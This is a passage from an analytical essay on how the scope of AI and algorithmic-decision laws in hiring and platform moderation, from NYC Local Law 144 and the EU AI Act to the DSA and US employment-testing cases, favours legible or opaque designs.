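Whether the law applies can depend on how a company groups its criteria. Suppose the software's score makes up 40 percent of an applicant's total and two interviewers' scores make up 30 percent each. The software's score has the largest share, so the law applies. If the company combines the interviewers' scores into a single "interview" criterion worth 60 percent, the law no longer applies, although every applicant's total stays the same.

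An investigator can check written weights. If recruiters glance at the ranking and form an impression, nobody can establish how much it counted, perhaps not even the recruiters. The department advises employers to record how they use electronic tools and what other methods they use, but only as a compliance tip. It is harder to show that the law applies to an employer that keeps no such record.

*Null Compliance* notes that two employers using the same model could have different legal duties, depending on how much influence each gives the model. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, so an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company has broken the law. Enforcement has done little to resolve this uncertainty. The researchers found audits from only 18 of 391 employers. The state comptroller later called the city's enforcement "ineffective",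 according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

While the department was still drafting the rule, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an advocacy group, objected that it was narrower than the statute. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, noted that the second draft had shortened "overrule or modify" to "overrule", which excluded tools that only adjust a human conclusion. In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the institute added that people usually make the final decision after software has sorted the applicants. It suspected that most job seekers scored by software would have no protection.

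A member of the public who signed as Tim made nearly the opposite complaint in the department's consultation. He argued that a person who scans a CV for ten seconds and rejects it on instinct leaves no record of the reasons, whereas a company that uses a skills test can at least point to a score. On this view, the law adds costs only to the part of hiring that people can check.

Large employers can't easily do without software, however. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, told the department that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, or about 29 per post. If its recruiters opened only the top few CVs in a ranking, the software alone would have rejected everyone else, and the law should apply. But outsiders rarely know how far down a ranking recruiters read.

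### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also separates learned systems from those that follow handwritten rules, but a recruiter's involvement is less likely to exempt an employer. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

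The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain both phrases. The Commission approved a draft of these non-binding guidelines in February 2025 and adopted them in July. The Commission reads "infers how to" as referring to how people build a system, so a system qualifies if its builders used machine learning or certain methods of reasoning from encoded knowledge. A system need not keep learning after release to qualify.

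The AI Act therefore doesn't cover the cut-off, though the GDPR's protections still apply if a computer rejects people without human involvement. The Act does cover the language model, because the Commission gives models that learn to predict the next piece of text as an example of machine learning.

The law may or may not cover the regression score. The Commission includes supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, and a regression on past hires fits that description. But it excludes systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". That passage seems to be about improving a calculation rather than scoring people, so an employer that relied on it would be taking a risk. Still, the employer could use it to argue that a simple regression is exempt, an argument that isn't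 available for a language model.

Some systems with handwritten rules count as AI. The Commission's examples include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which used knowledge encoded from doctors to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. A points table that uses knowledge encoded from experienced recruiters to draw conclusions from a CV is not obviously different. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary, argues that the examples lack "an obvious underlying logic" and worsen the contradictions over human-written rules.

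The Act's main duties apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and recruitment is one of the listed areas. BRCC's *When does AI become "high-risk"?* lists these duties as risk management, documentation, human oversight, monitoring and governance. They have not yet started. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and moved the start date for recruitment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

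According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a provider can avoid high-risk status for some systems in the listed areas, but not for those that profile people. Ranking applicants by their likely performance would normally count as profiling. Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 also treat a recruitment tool as potentially high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even if a person makes the final choice. The advisory ranking would therefore probably remain high-risk unless recruiters hardly used it.

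### Colorado, Illinois and California

Colorado has moved from regulating tools by the technique they use towards regulating them by their role in decisions. Its 2024 law covered high-risk "artificial intelligence". In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with one on "automated decision-making technology". *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) describes this as technology that processes personal data and generates outputs such as predictions and recommendations. The duties apply when the technology "materially influences" an important decision, including one about employment. On that description, the law would probably cover the cut-off as well as the language model, and the advisory ranking would not be exempt just because a recruiter may ignore it.

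The new law also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the duty to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It mostly requires notice, records and disclosure after an adverse outcome. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes that this depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

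Illinois combines the two approaches. Its amended Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, defines AI in nearly the same words as the EU, so it probably doesn't cover the cut-off. For tools it does cover, liability depends on whether their use has a discriminatory effect. The law also prohibits employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected traits. A claimant could find such a proxy more easily in a regression than in a language model, as with postcodes in lending.

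California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. This includes ordinary algorithms, so the rules apply to both the cut-off and the advisory ranking. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, which makes it harder for them to benefit from having no records.

California's privacy agency has separate rules for larger businesses that use automated technology for decisions such as hiring. These businesses must comply from January 2027, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. An employer can still avoid these rules by adding a recruiter who meets those conditions.

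### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law can apply to a hiring tool even if none of these definitions covers it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, rejected applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains that they are suing for disparate impact. Their claims therefore rest on the software's results.

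Workday sells the software to employers and did not itself reject the applicants. But the court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because the employers had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that the decision relied heavily on how automated the software was and how much authority it had. A vendor therefore has some reason to present its product as advice.

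In May 2025, the judge let the age claim go ahead as a collective action that other applicants could join. Employers use the software in different ways, but Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* warns that courts may still treat such a system as a "unified policy". Workday then argued that federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring impact claims. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, according to HR Dive, but the judge rejected it. Workday also failed to get claims under California law dismissed in June 2026, and in July the judge refused to let it appeal early on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

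Federal agencies are unlikely to bring many similar cases after the April 2025 executive order against disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has also deleted guidance it cited when it supported Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. But applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991. No agency can remove it from that statute the way the CFPB removed it from Regulation B.

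Liability for outcomes reduces the advantage of an opaque model, though a legible rule can still be easier to challenge. *Null Compliance* mentions a case the EEOC settled in 2023 over a system that automatically rejected all older applicants. If a person wrote that rejection rule, Local Law 144 would not require an audit of it, but the rule would be strong evidence of disparate treatment. Since *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* in 1988, claimants have also been able to bring disparate impact claims over subjective judgement, but they need records to show a pattern, and recruiters who work from impressions may leave few.

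### Which designs the definitions favour

| Screening method | Local Law 144 | EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Colorado, from January 2027 | Illinois | California civil rights rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | No | No | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Regression score | Probably | Disputed | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Language model's ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advisory ranking | Only if it counts most or overrules | Probably | If it materially influences the decision | Probably | Yes |

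Local Law 144, the AI Act and the Illinois law favour a legible design only if people wrote its rules by hand. A 12-line scorecard fitted to data gains at most some uncertainty about whether these laws cover it. Coverage under Colorado's law and California's civil rights rules depends more on a tool's role in the decision and gives little advantage to either kind of design. None of the definitions clearly favours an opaque model over a legible one, except that Local Law 144 may not cover written assessments without scores.

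Local Law 144 strongly favours undocumented human judgement. A company could replace its language model with handwritten rules to avoid the law's audit, but it would be cheaper to keep the model, tell recruiters to use their discretion and write down nothing about how much the model's ranking counts.

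## Content moderation and ranking: written rules as evidence

Most large online platforms use both written rules and learned models. The rules set out what users may post, while the models detect many of the posts that break them and determine how widely the rest spread. A platform therefore chooses how much of each decision an outsider can trace to a written rule.

Suppose a user posts that migrants from a neighbouring country are vermin. One platform has a written rule against comparing people to animals because of their nationality, and a reviewer removes the post under that rule. Another platform uses a model it trained on posts that reviewers had removed. The model gives this post a hate-speech score of 0.93, and the platform removes anything above 0.90. Ranking involves a similar choice. A platform can write a line of code that doubles the score of posts by paying subscribers, or it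 can include subscription status in a model's inputs and let the model learn how much weight to give it.

### What the Digital Services Act asks

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires platforms to explain both content removal and ranking. Its moderation duties apply whether a person, a written rule or a model made the decision, so its scope favours neither written rules nor models. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

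Under Article 14 of the Act, a platform's terms of service must describe its moderation policies and tools, including any algorithmic decision-making, in clear and plain language. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post or an account must send the user a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automation, identify the legal or contractual ground, explain why the content falls under it and tell the user how to seek redress. It must also be as precise and specific as "reasonably possible", but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the law supplies no benchmark for this standard. Platforms also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission runs.

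The first platform in the example can quote its rule and the word "vermin", while the second has to explain a score of 0.93. If the second platform's model was trained to enforce a single rule, the platform can cite that rule whenever the model flags a post. But to say what in the post broke the rule, the platform needs a human reviewer or an after-the-fact explanation.

For ranking, Article 27, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to state the most significant criteria in their recommendations and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform that doubles subscribers' scores can disclose that rule, while one that lets a model decide how to weigh subscription can list it as an input but may not know how much it counts.

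The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create, pay for yearly independent audits and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. Regulators can ask them to explain the logic of their ranking systems, and approved researchers can request internal data. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) note in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the Act neither lists source code among the things researchers may request nor excludes it. In principle, a legible design makes most of these duties easier to meet.

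### The reasons platforms give

The public database shows how platforms meet the duty to give reasons. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Platforms based 99.8 percent of them on their own terms of service and only 0.2 percent on the law. How precisely they identified the broken term had little to do with how much they automated:

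| Platform | Who decided, according to the platform | Ground cited most often |
|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | Software, in most or all cases | Promotional overlay on an image (37%) |
| TikTok | Software, in most or all cases | Harassment and bullying (32.9%) |
| Pinterest | Mostly people | Adult content (87.4%) |
| Facebook | Software, in some cases | Section 3.2 of the terms of service (100%) |

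Facebook had detailed public rules by then, yet it cited the same general section every time. TikTok and Google Shopping were more specific about the rule but not about the facts. Google Shopping used one stock paragraph in 99.5 percent of its statements, and 98.5 percent of TikTok's gave no fact except that TikTok had investigated on its own initiative. AliExpress, which also left most decisions to software, gave the most specific reasons. It told one seller that a product looked too much like another brand's logo. A platform that automates its decisions can therefore still give useful reasons, at least for simple commercial rules.

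Later studies found little improvement. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) compared the database's first 100 days with a similar period a year later. Across eight social media platforms, the average share of statements that used the vague category "scope of platform service" fell only from 42.68 to 41.04 percent. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more. Specific labels can help researchers explain removals. When LinkedIn labelled a spike of removed comments in September 2024 as election misinformation, the researchers could connect the removals to the European elections. They could not do this for the other spikes they examined.

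Platforms' accounts of their own automation are also unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) studied 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. TikTok reported mostly full automation, while X reported almost none, although it removed posts nearly instantly, which human reviewers could hardly do. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their published reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. YouTube reported making about 30 million removals on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, excluding advertisements, but the database held only 170,000 of them.

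The database's categories may encourage vague answers. Ranucci and colleagues point out that a platform must choose one of 17 categories, including a catch-all for other breaches of its terms. Adult content can fit the catch-all, and any breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so the catch-all is always a true answer. They also used a language model to match the categories to the terms of 31 services, but in a small test a human reader agreed with fewer than a third of its choices. The overlap in the categories is stronger evidence, because anyone can check it in the published list.

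A user may receive a fuller explanation than the database does. But if one stock sentence satisfies the duty, the platform with a readable rule against "vermin" gains nothing over the one with a score of 0.93. Regulators have mostly pursued other problems. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users properly explain or support their appeals. In December, it fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmark, its advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers. In February 2026, it made preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive features such as infinite scroll. None of these actions penalised a platform for giving vague reasons, so in practice the duty gives legible designs little advantage.

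### Facebook's hate-speech rules

Written rules can also embarrass the platform that wrote them. In June 2017, the news organisation ProPublica published internal documents that Facebook used to train reviewers to recognise hate speech. According to one slide, Facebook protected white men but not female drivers or black children.

Facebook's rules protected people on the basis of race, sex, religion and several other traits, but not age or occupation. A group lost protection if its definition included any unprotected trait. "White men" were protected because the group was defined only by race and sex. Reviewers could leave up attacks on "black children," a group defined partly by age, and "female drivers," a group defined partly by occupation.

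Anyone who read the formula could apply it to new cases and object to the results. If Facebook had relied only on a model that behaved the same way, an outsider would have needed to submit many similar posts about different groups and compare the outcomes. Even then, Facebook could have called the pattern an accident of the training data. The slide, by contrast, showed that someone had considered the case of black children and taught reviewers the result.

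The rules also let outsiders check whether Facebook followed them. Later in 2017, ProPublica asked the company about 49 decisions on offensive posts, and Facebook admitted that its reviewers had been wrong in 22 of them. Outsiders can identify this kind of mistake only if they know what the reviewers were supposed to do.

Facebook kept its written rules and, in April 2018, published the detailed guidelines its reviewers used. It later protected age when combined with another protected trait, which closed the gap for black children. The written rules still exposed it to criticism. When Meta, its parent company, loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, critics could quote the new wording within hours. A leak of Meta's rules for chatbots caused a similar scandal later that year.

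Meanwhile, models did more of the moderation. By Facebook's own count, its systems found 38 percent of the hate speech it acted on in early 2018 before any user reported it, and about 97 percent in late 2020. The volume of posts is enough to explain that growth, but relying more on models made the published rules a poorer guide to what happened to a given post, because a model trained to enforce a rule may have learned a slightly different one.

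### X's ranking code

X's code shows in more detail a move from written choices to learned ones. In March 2023 the company, then called Twitter, published much of the code that ranked posts. Readers soon found labels for four kinds of author: "author_is_elon", after the owner Elon Musk, "author_is_power_user", "author_is_democrat" and "author_is_republican".

The labels looked like evidence of favouritism, but Twitter officials said their only purpose was to track how posts by different groups performed (Capelouto, Semafor, 2023). Anil Dash, a technology executive who criticised the release as incomplete and dishonest, told Fortune (2023) that the truth about the labels was probably boring. Twitter soon removed the code containing them from its public files, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk comments on his name being hardcoded into Twitter's algorithm*. The removal made the labels harder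 to find but did not show whether the tracking had stopped.

Other parts of the 2023 code did affect ranking. Bekavac and Mayer found that it multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. A companion file gave the weights for different kinds of engagement. A reply had 27 times the weight of a like, rising to 150 times if the post's author engaged with that reply. A model predicted how likely the viewer was to do each of these things, and the system multiplied each probability by its weight and added the results. If a viewer had a 10 percent chance of liking a post and a 2 percent chance of replying, then, counting a like as 1, the post scored

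0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 27 = 0.64

Although the reply was less likely than the like, it contributed more than five times as much. Anyone could see from the weights that the company had chosen to reward conversation, or argument, over approval. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics considered these weights the most important thing the release revealed.

Bekavac and Mayer then examined a large update from 2025, tracing decisions back from the feed through about 615,000 lines of code. The explicit boosts for paying authors no longer ran. The checkmark had become an input to a ranking model that X did not publish, so the researchers could not tell from the code whether paying still helped. X could also use Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, to label posts as "spam" or "low quality", but the release did not include the label definitions or Grok's instructions. All 30 engagement weights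 appeared as zero because X set the real values elsewhere. The researchers found 13 places where running code depended on something missing from the release.

In January 2026, X published a new system. In its description, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the company says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a fact that engineers choose and calculate for a model, such as an author's reputation score. The new model, based on Grok, instead learns from each user's history of likes, replies and other actions. According to Social Media Today, Musk said AI alone had driven the ranking since November.

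The same description shows that people still make many of the choices. It lists 12 filters, including one for old posts and one for spam and violence. The model predicts 15 actions, and the system combines these predictions using weights, as before. Other steps lower the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

| | 2023 code | 2025 code | January 2026 description |
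|---|---|---|---|
| Paid checkmark | Multiplies the score by 4 or 2 | Enters a model with unknown effect | System retrieves it, but any effect on ranking is unclear |
| Engagement weights | Published in a companion file | Real values withheld | Formula given without values |
| Spam and abuse | Some training code published | Grok's labels undefined | Filter named, criteria not given |

X's ranking choices therefore became less legible between 2023 and 2026, though the company still published code. None of these sources shows that public scrutiny caused the change. The reason X gives in its description is that removing hand-made features greatly simplified its data systems. X may also have expected the model to predict engagement better. A company that wanted only to avoid scrutiny could have stopped publishing its code, but PPC Land reported that Musk promised monthly updates.

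The change still affected what outsiders could prove. Bekavac and Mayer cite the 2023 multipliers as evidence that X linked payment to reach, and the European consumer group BEUC argues that posts promoted through a paid subscription may need advertising labels. To show the same link in the newer system, a researcher would need access to the model to run it on matching posts with and without the checkmark. In its note *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubts that the code provides much clarity while Grok's role in ranking remains uncertain.

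Regulators still examined the opaque system, however. When the Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026, it also extended an existing inquiry into X's recommendations to cover the switch to a Grok-based system.

### Speech protection and liability in the United States

US constitutional law may give platforms a reason to keep people in charge of their policies. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate content. The Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but the majority also said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards. It did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any independent content standards.

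Justice Barrett addressed that gap in a concurring opinion. She wrote that the First Amendment protects people's judgement when they decide to remove posts that take a certain position and build an algorithm to find them, even if software does most of the deleting. She was less sure about owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and simply ask it to remove hateful content. In that case, a language model decides what counts as hateful, and it is unclear whether any person has made an expressive choice.

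On this reasoning, a platform with a written rule against comparing migrants to vermin has the strongest claim to protection. A platform that trains a model to apply that rule should have nearly as strong a claim. One that gave a language model the single instruction "remove hate" would have a weaker claim, and so might one that ranked posts purely by predicted engagement. X says its model learns relevance from engagement history, which sounds close to the kind of feed whose protection the majority left undecided, although X could point to its filters and weights as human choices.

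This advantage is uncertain, because Barrett wrote only for herself and raised questions without settling them. But lower courts have begun to ask how a feed works. In September 2025, a federal appeals court left in place most of California's limits on personalised feeds for children, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on the facts of each platform. A platform that wants to defeat such a law now has a reason to make sure it can describe the editorial policy behind its feed.

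Platforms can also be liable for their own expression. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to the girl. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for other people's content. In August 2024, a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not block claims based on them.

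A platform that describes its ranking as an editorial policy may therefore gain protection from state regulation but lose some protection from lawsuits. This could encourage a platform to say its model only gives users what they want. But TikTok's feed was a learned system, and the court still treated its recommendations as TikTok's speech. Other courts disagree about liability, and in February 2025 one appeals court held that Section 230 protected Facebook from a suit over its recommendations. So far, *Anderson* offers little evidence that a less legible model would protect a platform better than a written policy.

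### Gaming published rules

Platforms often say they can't publish their full rules because spammers and abusive users would learn to evade them. In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, data scientist Eli Talbert argues that this danger is serious when people have strong incentives to beat the system, they can work out how their actions affect it, and it measures something different from what its owner cares about. Search engines meet all three conditions. Once website owners learned what raised their ranking, an industry grew up to supply those signals without making pages more informative.

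Ranking weights carry the same risk. An author who knows that a reply counts 27 times as much as a like can end every post with a provocative question and answer the people who respond. This takes little effort and need not improve the posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned of this when X released its weights in 2023. Bekavac and Mayer found that much of the commentary on the 2025 code consisted of informal guides, some on how to reach more people. They did not measure whether the advice worked.

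The argument is weaker for the content rules themselves. A user who learns of the rule against comparing migrants to vermin and stops making such comparisons has done what the platform wanted. Someone determined to evade the rule may use a coded word, but people do this under secret systems too. TikTok users write "unalive" instead of "kill" because they suspect the usual word will limit a video's reach. Cofone and Strandburg mention Uber drivers who compared notes online to exploit the company's system for managing them. Uber later found and closed some of the loopholes. Secrecy made the gaming slower and less certain but did not prevent it.

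Cofone and Strandburg also point out that users cannot game a designer's choice of objective, training data or type of model. A platform could therefore publish its content rules, explain what its ranking is supposed to achieve and report its error rates without giving users much help in evading moderation. It would have a better reason to withhold lists of banned words, the 0.90 threshold and the exact weights. Keeping these secret would not make its design opaque, just as a secret scorecard does not make a lender's design opaque.

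Keeping weights secret harms accountability more, because they show most clearly what a platform has decided to reward. They also change often. X had already updated its published table once by the time the Knight Institute wrote about it, so an old copy might be of little use to a spammer and might mislead a researcher about the current feed. Bekavac and Mayer propose that approved researchers use the DSA to request the values in use, which would not require X to show them to every user.

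## What organisations did when formal selection cost more

X replaced written multipliers with a learned model, but nobody outside the company can show that scrutiny was the reason. US employers left a longer record of how they responded when a rule made a readable method expensive. From the early 1970s, federal law required them to justify any selection test that rejected one racial group far more often than another. Many stopped testing, and some probably went back to interviews and supervisors' impressions, which are less legible than a scorecard because nobody has to write them down.

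### Griggs and the cost of a test

Before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, let black employees work only in its lowest-paid department. It then began to require a high school diploma or passing scores on two tests for better jobs, and these requirements disqualified black workers at much higher rates, according to FindLaw. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously held that requirements with this effect are illegal unless they relate to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Duke Power had not shown that the diploma or the tests related to job performance.

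One of the tests, the Wonderlic, has 50 questions and takes 12 minutes. A pass mark on such a test is a legible design, since anyone with the answer key can re-mark an applicant's answers and see why the applicant failed. The pass mark also makes disparities between groups easy to measure. Under a federal rule of thumb, a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. A think-tank paper named after the case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (O'Keefe and Vedder 2008), gives the example of a factory test passed by 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of black applicants. The ratio is 0.67, so the factory has to justify the test.

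Employers usually did this by validating the test, which means gathering evidence that it measures what they use it to measure. *Testing for Special Skills in Employment*, a 1976 note in the Duke Law Journal, describes the main methods:

| Type of study | What the employer does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Tests all applicants, hires them whatever their scores, and later compares the scores with their work | The employer must hire people it would normally reject |
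| Concurrent | Tests current staff and compares the scores with ratings of their work | Current staff may differ from applicants, for instance because they have had training |
| Content | Analyses the job and tests only the knowledge or skills it requires | Suits tests of present knowledge, but not of general aptitude |

A school board could use a content study to defend a history test for history teachers, even if the highest scorers were not the best teachers. An employer that wanted to rank applicants by general ability needed one of the other two studies, which a small employer could hardly run. If test scores and job performance correlate at 0.3, a study needs about 85 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. To reach that number, a company with 20 vacancies a year would have to hire people regardless of their scores for more than four years.

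Paying for a study did not guarantee legal safety either. Georgia Power hired an industrial psychologist to validate its tests, but in 1973 a federal appeals court found that the study fell far short of the official guidelines. In *The Georgia Power Case*, Gleisner (1974) advised lawyers with employer clients and argued that the guidelines had gone too far. He quoted an earlier commentary's warning that the guidelines would push the cost of testing "beyond tolerable limits" for many employers. He noted that an employer that did not want to pay could drop the test or stop objective testing altogether.

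On paper, employers that dropped a test still had to justify unequal results. The EEOC defined tests broadly enough to include scored interviews and rating scales. *Subjective Employment Practices* (Rose, 1988) explains that the EEOC's guidelines also covered casual, unscored interviews if they led to unequal results. David Rose had run the Justice Department section that litigated job discrimination cases and had helped write the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which called for employers to turn informal methods with unequal results into scored ones and validate them where possible. The Uniform Guidelines' *Questions & Answers* state that any selection process with an adverse impact is unlawful unless the employer has validated or otherwise justified it.

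So the scope of the federal rules did not favour informal judgement. But a test gave claimants a specific practice to challenge and a list of scores, while an employer that relied on impressions might leave them with neither. Until 1988, it was also unclear whether courts would apply *Griggs* to selection based on impressions.

### How many employers stopped testing

Testing was spreading before *Griggs*. O'Keefe and Vedder cite surveys in which the share of employers using some kind of personnel test rose from 64 percent in 1958 to 84 percent in 1963. Gleisner cites a law review's report, published soon after the ruling, that many companies had dropped aptitude tests because of it. On 3 September 1975, the Wall Street Journal ran a front-page story headlined "Failing System: Job Tests Are Dropped". The Duke note cites the story as evidence that strict court review had stopped the growth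 of testing and probably reversed it.

Madigan, Scott and colleagues (1986) wrote in *Employment Testing* that the use of psychological tests had fallen steadily for most of the previous 20 years because validation was difficult and expensive. However, *Employment Testing and the Federal Executive Agency Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, a law review note on guidelines issued in 1976, still called tests "pervasive" in both public and private employment. These accounts make a decline likely, but none of them counts the same employers before and after *Griggs*, so the share that cut back on testing could have been a tenth or a half.

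Later surveys don't settle the matter because their questions differed. *How Many U.S. Companies Use Employment Tests?*, a page from SIOP, the professional society for industrial psychologists, summarises a 2001 survey in which 68 percent of employers tested job skills, 41 percent tested basic literacy or maths, and only 20 percent tested cognitive ability. Comparing that 20 percent with the 84 percent from 1963 would be misleading, because the earlier figure covered personnel tests of any kind.

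O'Keefe and Vedder think employers changed the kind of test they used. By 2008, employers were mostly using personality tests and narrow tests of skills the job plainly required, such as using a particular computer program. A spreadsheet test for a job that involves spreadsheets is as legible as the Wonderlic and easier to justify. To the extent that employers made this change, *Griggs* had the effect the Court intended and did not reward opacity.

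Evidence about what else replaced the tests is thin. The Duke note only forecast a short-run return to subjective evaluation, possibly followed by hiring quotas or better tests. O'Keefe and Vedder propose that employers began using college degrees in place of intelligence tests. College enrolment grew from 5.8 million in 1970 to 17.5 million in 2005, but they acknowledge that this growth had many causes and that they have not proved their case. A degree requirement would also have been an odd way to seek legal safety, because *Griggs* had struck down a diploma requirement along with the tests. Even if employers did make this substitution, it would not have made hiring much less legible, because a degree requirement is a written rule that anyone can check.

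### Reasons other than the law

The decline that Madigan and colleagues describe began in the mid-1960s, several years before *Griggs*. The EEOC had already issued its first testing guidelines in 1966, but employers who couldn't fill their vacancies also had a reason to relax tests, whatever the law said. In 1968, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights described employers who were short of workers and had begun to question their old recruiting methods, including tests and minimum requirements.

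Psychologists were also unsure how useful the tests were. Validation studies of similar tests for similar jobs often gave very different results, so psychologists generally accepted that a test might work in one workplace and fail in another. An employer that dropped its test may simply have decided the test was poor.

Testing recovered when someone other than the employer paid for validation, which is better evidence that cost mattered. In the 1970s, the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt argued that the inconsistent results of validation studies came mostly from small samples and other statistical errors. Hunter then pooled 515 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of 12 tests that public employment offices had used since 1947, and concluded that it predicted performance in every kind of job. On that basis, the US Employment Service began offering employers test results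 and told them they did not need to run their own studies. By 1986, offices in at least 25 states were taking part. Michigan's offices tested 73,600 applicants in 1985 and sent employers more than 26,000 people selected this way. Officials at the pilot office in Roanoke, Virginia, said employers were using the service more.

The programme reduced both legal exposure and cost, so it is hard to separate the two. If an employer had set the pass mark for cognitive ability at the majority group's average, about half of that group would have passed, compared with 23 percent of black applicants, a ratio of 0.46 and far below four-fifths. The Employment Service avoided this by ranking black, Hispanic and other applicants separately, so that the 70th percentile of one group counted the same as the 70th percentile of another.

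That removed the disparity but added a racial distinction to the formula. Madigan and colleagues noticed that the federal guidelines appeared to prohibit this as disparate treatment, and Congress banned such score adjustments in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. An interviewer who quietly made the same allowance for black applicants would also have broken the law, but without leaving a formula as evidence.

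### A brief interview as an escape

Clara Watson, a black employee of a Texas bank with about 80 staff, applied for four promotions in 1980 and 1981, and the bank gave all four to white colleagues. It had no precise criteria for these jobs and relied on the judgement of its supervisors, all of whom were white. Rose gives figures, which the bank did not rebut, showing that black people made up 21 percent of its job applicants but received less than 5 percent of its offers. On those figures, they received offers at most about a fifth as often as other applicants. Black employees also got lower ratings, which cost them $46 a month on average. A vice president who testified that they performed as well as white employees could not explain the difference in ratings.

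Lower courts held that Watson had to prove intentional discrimination, because disparate impact did not apply to a discretionary system. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule, and all eight participating justices agreed that disparate impact can apply to subjective methods. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, an employer like Duke Power could keep its diploma requirement and its test, add a brief interview, and call the whole system subjective. The employer could then give the test almost as much weight as before without risking a disparate impact claim, as long as the test did not completely determine the result.

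Rose had made the same argument a few months earlier. He warned that exempting subjective methods would give employers "a substantial incentive" to use them wherever possible, and to mix them into objective procedures as a defence.

The bank objected that it could not prove the value of subjective judgements at a reasonable cost. It argued that no standard test measures tact, loyalty or common sense, and that success in jobs that depend on them is also hard to measure. Employers, it said, would therefore adopt secret quotas to avoid being sued. The federal government supported the bank and said it could not find one reported case in which an employer had formally validated a subjective process.

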